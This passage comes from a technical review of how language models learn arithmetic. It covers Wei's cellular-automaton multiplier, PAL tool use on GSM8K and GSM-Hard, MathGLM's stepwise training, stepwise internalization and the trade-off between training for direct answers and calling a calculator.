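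Their broader conclusion, that this kind of training doesn't encourage networks to learn long-range dependencies, is too strong. Shen and colleagues' network learned to multiply numbers of up to 12 digits by predicting the next token, with no hint about the running sum.

### Is long-range dependency a mirage?

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to *long-range dependency*, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on many digits elsewhere in the text. Wei argues that this dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them in a single pass. On paper, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring digits and a carry. Wei calls a difficulty a *mirage* if another combination of layout and architecture removes it, needs a simpler rule and works on longer inputs.

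To show that this is possible, Wei built a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all update repeatedly by the same rule, with each cell depending only on its immediate neighbours. The numbers are in binary. At the start, the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ contains the partial product $a_i b_j$, and there are empty rows below for the rest of the answer. At every step, two things happen:

1. Each value outside the first column moves one row down and one column towards the first.
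2. In the first column, every two ones in the same row become a single one in the row below, which is a carry.

For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the first column changes like this:

| Step | 32s | 16s | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
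| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

By step 2, all the partial products have arrived in the first column. The 2 in the fours place then moves upwards as a series of carries until the column reads 100011, which is 35. A sixth step changes nothing, so the calculation is finished.

Wei trained a network with 321 weights to learn this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits, rather than programming it into the automaton. The network then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,234 decimal digits, without a mistake. Above 16 bits, Wei tested only 50 pairs per length, too few to rule out an error rate of a few per cent. But all ten training runs with this design succeeded, and a rule that was even slightly wrong would probably fail somewhere in thousands of steps.

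The grid makes the automaton's task much easier. It supplies every partial product, lined up by place, so the network only has to add them and handle the carries. Those steps are still the hardest part for small transformers, but lining up the digits is also a large part of the difficulty. Each cell also has a second number that shows whether its value is odd or even, which makes carries easier to detect.

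Wei also generated random intermediate states of the grid and trained the automaton to produce the correct next state from each. This is closer to training with written steps than to answer-only training, and it gives far more guidance than the eight running sums in Bai and colleagues' hint. Comparing the automaton with transformers trained only on answers therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from the layout.

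The automaton also needs more steps for longer numbers, from 18 at 16 bits to 4,106 at 4,096 bits. Information still has to cross the grid, one cell at a time. Wei doesn't count this as long-range dependency, comparing it to sunlight, which takes eight minutes to reach the Earth but doesn't act at a distance. That definition is reasonable, but a transformer that has to answer directly still has only a fixed number of layers in which to move information. Wei also concedes that the total work grows with the cube of the numbers' length, faster than for a transformer, and that the experiments cover only binary numbers.

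Wei's most direct comparison gave small transformers and Mamba the same grid and training. They all learned to predict a single step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they applied it repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention, which spreads differently over a larger grid. The experiment shows that these transformers can't reliably repeat a local rule on longer numbers, but it doesn't test whether a transformer could go from the grid to the product in one pass at a fixed length. Wei accepts that transformers have enough capacity for fixed lengths.

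The two sides disagree less than it seems, because "long-range" can mean two things. One is the distance between digits in the text. Wei is probably right that this isn't the real obstacle, since Satariyan and colleagues' spaces roughly double those distances yet make multiplication learnable. The other is the number of partial products that can affect one digit, which no layout changes, whether a line or a grid. The leading digit of the product of two 4-digit numbers can depend on all 16 partial products. The automaton combines them a few at a time over as many steps as it needs, while a transformer that answers directly has to learn to combine them within its fixed number of layers.

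## How much of a calculator's advantage on word problems training removes

Bare multiplications test only whether a model can calculate. In a word problem, the model also has to work out what to calculate, and a calculator doesn't help with that. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 back from a shop. A language model asked how many loaves were left did every calculation correctly, but it subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them and answered 62 instead of 74.

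*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) proposes testing set-up and calculation separately. In the set-up test, the model writes the expression for a problem without working it out, using either letters or the actual numbers. In the calculation test, it gets the finished expression, here 200 − 93 − 39 + 6, and only has to find the result. A calculator would help a model that writes this expression and miscalculates it, but not one that sets the problem up incorrectly as 200 − 93 − 39 − 6.

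A tool may still help the model set up a word problem, because writing a program requires the model to name every quantity and spell out every operation.

### Writing programs instead of answers

Gao and colleagues compared the three conditions on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems in English. They used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, without changing its weights. The prompt contained a few solved examples, which showed only answers, steps in words, or short Python programs, depending on the condition. In the tool condition, Codex wrote a program for the new problem and a Python interpreter ran it.

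They also tested two variants. In one, Codex wrote the program but had to work out the result itself. In the other, it wrote the whole solution as a single line of code, such as 5 + 2 + 2, and the interpreter evaluated it.

| What Codex wrote | What did the calculation | GSM8K problems right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | Codex | 19.7% |
| A program, then the answer | Codex | 23.2% |
| One line of code | Python | 47.8% |
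| Steps in words, then the answer | Codex | 65.6% |
| A program with several steps | Python | 72.0% |

The tool beats a direct answer by 52 percentage points but beats written steps by only 6.4, so writing out the working closes most of the arithmetic gap on these problems. Gao and colleagues report that earlier experiments gained 2.3 points by adding a plain calculator to Codex's written steps. The remaining 4 points or so would then come from writing a program, but this split is approximate because the two figures come from different experiments.

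The small gain from a calculator is unsurprising, because half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Codex could handle these one operation at a time. But it got only 23.2% right when it had to write a whole program without intermediate results and then state the final result, which in effect meant doing a multi-step calculation all at once.

Breaking the solution into steps also matters when Python does all the arithmetic, since a single line of code scored 24 points lower than a full program. Replacing variable names like "bagel_cost" with single letters lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 59.0%, and adding comments that explained the letters raised it to 69.0%. The program seems to help partly by keeping each number connected to what it represents.

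The tool helps only if the model can write programs well. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, scored 26.5% with written steps and 8.6% with the tool. Its successor, text-davinci-002, scored 46.9% with written steps and 65.8% with the tool.

### Larger numbers in the same problems

Gao and colleagues built GSM-Hard to make the calculation harder without changing the stories. They replaced one number in each GSM8K problem with a random number of up to seven digits. The table shows Codex's results on GSM-Hard and on two easier collections, SingleOp, whose problems need one operation, and MultiArith, whose problems need several.

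| Condition | SingleOp | MultiArith | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 93.1% | 44.0% | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Written steps | 91.9% | 95.9% | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Tool | 94.6% | 99.2% | 72.0% | 61.2% |

The condition hardly affects accuracy on problems with one operation and small numbers. When problems have several operations, written steps are nearly as accurate as a tool. The tool has a large lead over written steps only on GSM-Hard, where it is 38 points ahead. Putting large numbers in the solved examples raised accuracy with written steps only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

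Many of the new errors are miscalculations. In one problem, a bag has a 5% discount. Codex correctly wrote that the customer pays 95% of the price and got 133 for a price of 140. For a price of 3,921,772.0722, it wrote the same sentences but gave 3,730,654.0682, about 0.13% too high. Gao and colleagues compared 25 such pairs of solutions, found nearly identical reasoning in 16, and concluded that arithmetic was the main cause of failure.

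That count is a little too high. One pair counted as identical is about the price of contact lenses. With the original numbers, Codex ignored a 10% discount. With the large number, it applied the discount but charged for one box instead of two.

The tool condition also lost 11 points on GSM-Hard, although Python doesn't miscalculate. This may be partly because the new numbers make some stories absurd. One problem describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars in total, of which 9,318,738 are red, and the expected answer is −46,593,607 yellow cars.

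The answer key could also favour the tool. For most problems, Gao and colleagues calculated the new answer by putting the new number into a program that Codex had written for the original problem. A program that got the original answer right only by luck would produce a wrong key, which Codex could match by repeating its mistake. They checked 25 of the programs and found no errors, so this effect is probably small.

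*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows directly that large numbers can disrupt how a model sets up a problem. It separates logical errors from arithmetic errors in solutions to GSM8K-type problems with increasingly large numbers. The table shows how often six of the ten models tested made a logical error.

| Model | Original numbers | Highest of six levels |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 43.3% |
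| Gemma 2 2B | 18% | 38.5% |
| WizardMath 7B | 7% | 19.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 5.3% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 4% |

As the numbers got larger, the logical error rate more than doubled in three of the four smaller models but hardly changed in GPT-4o and o3-mini. Arithmetic mistakes therefore explain only part of the smaller models' lower scores on large numbers, and a calculator would recover only part of the loss. GPT-4o and o3-mini set up problems almost equally well whatever the size of the numbers, so a calculator could fix most of the additional errors they make on larger ones.

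### MathGLM on Chinese school problems

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the need for a calculator by training on word problems as well as bare arithmetic. Their arithmetic and word-problem models are both called MathGLM, but the word-problem models start from the weights of the general-purpose GLM models, so the arithmetic models' high scores don't apply to them.

The training data came from Ape210K, a collection of 210,000 Chinese primary-school problems. Each original solution is an expression followed immediately by its value. Yang and colleagues rewrote the solutions to carry out one operation at a time, as in the arithmetic networks' training data.

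They then trained GLM-10B, a model with 10 billion weights, on each version and tested it on 5,000 problems, scoring the expression and the answer separately. The table's last column is the difference between the two scores.

| Training solutions | Expressions right | Answers right | What a calculator could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value given at once | 71.38% | 41.24% | 30.1 points |
| Value worked out in steps | 69.08% | 58.68% | 10.4 points |

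Rebuilding the data raised answer accuracy from 41.24% to 58.68%, a gain of 17.4 percentage points. The "absolute gain of 42.29%" in the paper's introduction is actually the relative gain.

A calculator would evaluate every correct expression accurately, so letting it do the arithmetic for the model trained on steps would raise the score from 58.68% to at least 69.08%. Learning to write out the calculation removed about two thirds of the calculator's advantage, leaving roughly 10 points. The model still does not answer directly, because it writes the expression and the steps before its final answer.

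The model correctly calculated 85% of its right expressions, compared with 58% after training on the original data, assuming every right answer came from a right expression. That assumption could fail in a few cases, because a miscalculation can cancel out a mistake in the set-up, or the marking can reject an unusual expression that has the right value. The model would then have miscalculated more of its right expressions than these figures imply.

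The other five models that Yang and colleagues trained on the rebuilt data have the same weakness. Their expressions were right 7 to 17 percentage points more often than their answers.

Set-up errors are the larger problem. About 31% of the expressions were wrong, three times the share of answers that a calculator could correct. This agrees with the researchers' own analysis, in which misunderstanding the question was a common error.

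Training on steps also made the expressions slightly worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model uses some of its capacity to learn the steps. With a calculator available, the original data would have been the better choice. The model trained on it would have scored at least 71.38%, compared with 58.68% for the model trained on steps and 59.57% for GPT-4.

In a test of how much training data the models need, GLM-10B got only 38.10% of answers right after training on 200,000 problems. This is 20 percentage points lower than the paper's main result, and Yang and colleagues don't explain why.

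### Direct answers to word problems

MathGLM's word-problem models write out their working. Deng and colleagues applied stepwise internalization to GSM8K to see whether a model could solve word problems without writing anything before the answer. They used an enlarged training set of about 378,000 problems with short written solutions. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model got right.

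| Model | Direct, answer-only training | Direct, stepwise internalization | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 35 | 44 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |

Deng and colleagues didn't test these models with a tool, but the written-steps score is a reasonable substitute on GSM8K because a calculator added so little to Codex's written steps. Mistral scores 30 points lower when trained only on answers than when it writes out its steps. Stepwise internalization recovers 13 of those points, a little under half. The two GPT-2 models recover more than 60% of their shortfall, but their written-steps scores are much lower than Mistral's.

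Phi-3 gained only 3 points, although it scored highest of the four models when it wrote out its steps. With about 1,300 test problems, a gain that small could be due to chance. Deng and colleagues don't explain why Phi-3 gained so little. Their nine-digit multiplication runs showed that an unlucky random seed can make the method fail, which may have happened here, but there could be another cause.

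Mistral's 51% is higher than the 44% that GPT-4 got with direct answers. This is weak evidence of the two models' relative abilities, because Mistral had trained on hundreds of thousands of similar problems and GPT-4 had only five solved examples in its prompt.

#### Why a fixed algorithm is easier to internalize

GPT-2 Small learned to do nine-digit multiplication directly with 99% accuracy, but it reached only 30% on GSM8K. The length of the intermediate steps can't explain this gap, because a typical GSM8K test solution has 24 tokens of steps, while a nine-digit multiplication has 246.

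A more likely reason is that multiplication always uses the same steps in the same order. The first token of the working is always the last digit of the same partial product, so when training removes that token, the network has to learn to do one calculation internally and can practise it on every example. In a word problem, the first step may be to multiply a price by a quantity or to add up two days' sales. When training removes one token there, the network has to learn to do many different calculations internally and to work out from the text which one applies.

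This also weakens the advantage of removing the steps gradually. In the task that Tsilivis and colleagues analysed, each removal requires the network to add only one position to a calculation it has already learned. Word problems don't form such an orderly sequence. Their solutions also differ in length, so at any stage of training some problems have no steps left while others still have half.

The model also has fewer tokens in which to calculate the answer to a word problem. A nine-digit product takes about 19 tokens, each with its own pass through the layers, but a typical GSM8K answer takes only two. Before writing the first, the model must interpret the story, choose the operations and do nearly all of the arithmetic.

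Finally, a script can generate as many multiplications as training needs, and they all follow the rule exactly. New word problems are harder to produce, and even a large collection covers only some of the situations a test might describe. These explanations fit the results, but Deng and colleagues didn't test them. One test would be to internalize the steps for word problems that share the same structure and differ only in their numbers.

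### Effects on other abilities

Training changes the whole model, so improving its arithmetic can make it worse at other tasks. Yang and colleagues say that training GLM only on mathematics damages its general abilities. To limit this, they also trained a version on a mixture of Ape210K and general instructions in Chinese. That version got 67.02% of expressions and 56.60% of answers right, about 2 points less on each than the version trained only on mathematics.

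The comparison of the two kinds of training covers only mathematics, so it shows how much mixing in other text lowers mathematics performance but not how much general ability the mixture preserves. Prompting a model to write programs, as Gao and colleagues did, does not reduce its general ability, because the weights stay the same.

Symbolic training data doesn't have to harm a language model, at least if the model sees a small amount of it before ordinary text. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on *procedural data*, such as sequences of balanced brackets and sorted lists, which simple algorithms generate and which have no ordinary meaning. When this data made up 0.1% to 0.3% of the total, it improved models of natural language, code and mathematical text. The natural-language model needed 55% as much ordinary text to do as well as it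 did without procedural data, and the mathematical one needed 86%.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how procedural data affects arithmetic. They trained two-layer transformers on one kind of procedural data, then on sums or products of five-digit numbers, with direct answers. The scores below are the percentage of correct digits, not exact-match accuracy.

| Data before arithmetic training | Addition | Multiplication |
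|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 42.7 |
| Nested brackets of 16 kinds | 87.8 | 39.4 |
| Merging two lists without duplicates | 48.6 | 63.5 |
| Deleting a given symbol from a list | 60.7 | 61.9 |

The best preparation for multiplication made addition worse, and the best preparation for addition slightly lowered the average for multiplication. These results show no sign of a general arithmetic skill that any abstract exercise would strengthen. The multiplication results are also far from useful, since one wrong digit makes the whole product wrong.

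These experiments measure transfer from abstract patterns to arithmetic, not from arithmetic to other skills, so they can't show that MathGLM's kind of training would have wider benefits.

### The cost of training and of a tool call

The cost of a training run, $F$, which for Deng and colleagues meant up to 24 hours on one graphics processor, pays off only if the direct answers are cheaper than tool calls. The number of questions needed to break even is

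$$N = \frac{F}{c_{\text{tool}} - c_{\text{direct}}}$$

where $c_{\text{tool}}$ and $c_{\text{direct}}$ are the costs per question. Suppose a direct answer saves a tenth of a second of the same processor's time. A full 24-hour run is 86,400 seconds, so it would break even after 864,000 questions. This leaves out failed runs, and for multiplication it buys a model that handles only one length of number.

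Training also saves fewer tokens per question than a comparison with written steps suggests. To multiply two nine-digit numbers with a tool call, the model mainly has to copy the factors, which takes about 20 tokens, and then report the result. A tool call therefore avoids most of the tokens that written steps use, without any training, and it works just as well for ninety-digit numbers.

On word problems, a program can be longer than the solution it replaces, so answering directly saves relatively more tokens. But direct answers are also less accurate. Mistral's direct answers after stepwise internalization were wrong on 49% of GSM8K problems, compared with 32% when it wrote out the steps. For most purposes, avoiding a third of the errors is worth a few dozen extra tokens.

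Extra computation can also reduce the tool's advantage without any training. Gao and colleagues had Codex solve each GSM8K problem 40 times with written steps and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy from 65.6% to 78.0%. The same procedure with programs gave 80.4%, so the tool's lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4. However, generating 40 solutions takes far more computation than running one program.

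Training a model to answer directly makes the most sense when a system has to answer a very large number of similar questions and can't wait for a tool. It is also useful where no tool is available, such as on an offline device or in a system whose operator doesn't let the model run code. The numbers should have a known maximum length, and the model should have been tested up to that length.

Even a model with a calculator benefits from being able to do some arithmetic directly. It needs a rough estimate of the result to detect that it has entered a wrong number, and calling a program for every 7 × 8 in a text would be wasteful. Current large models already answer such small problems reliably, so they don't need special training on long multiplications to get this benefit.

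Direct answers are also harder to check. Deng and colleagues list the loss of readable steps among their method's limitations. In the bakery problem, the written steps show that the model subtracted the returned loaves, but from "62" alone a reader couldn't tell whether it had misread the story or miscalculated.
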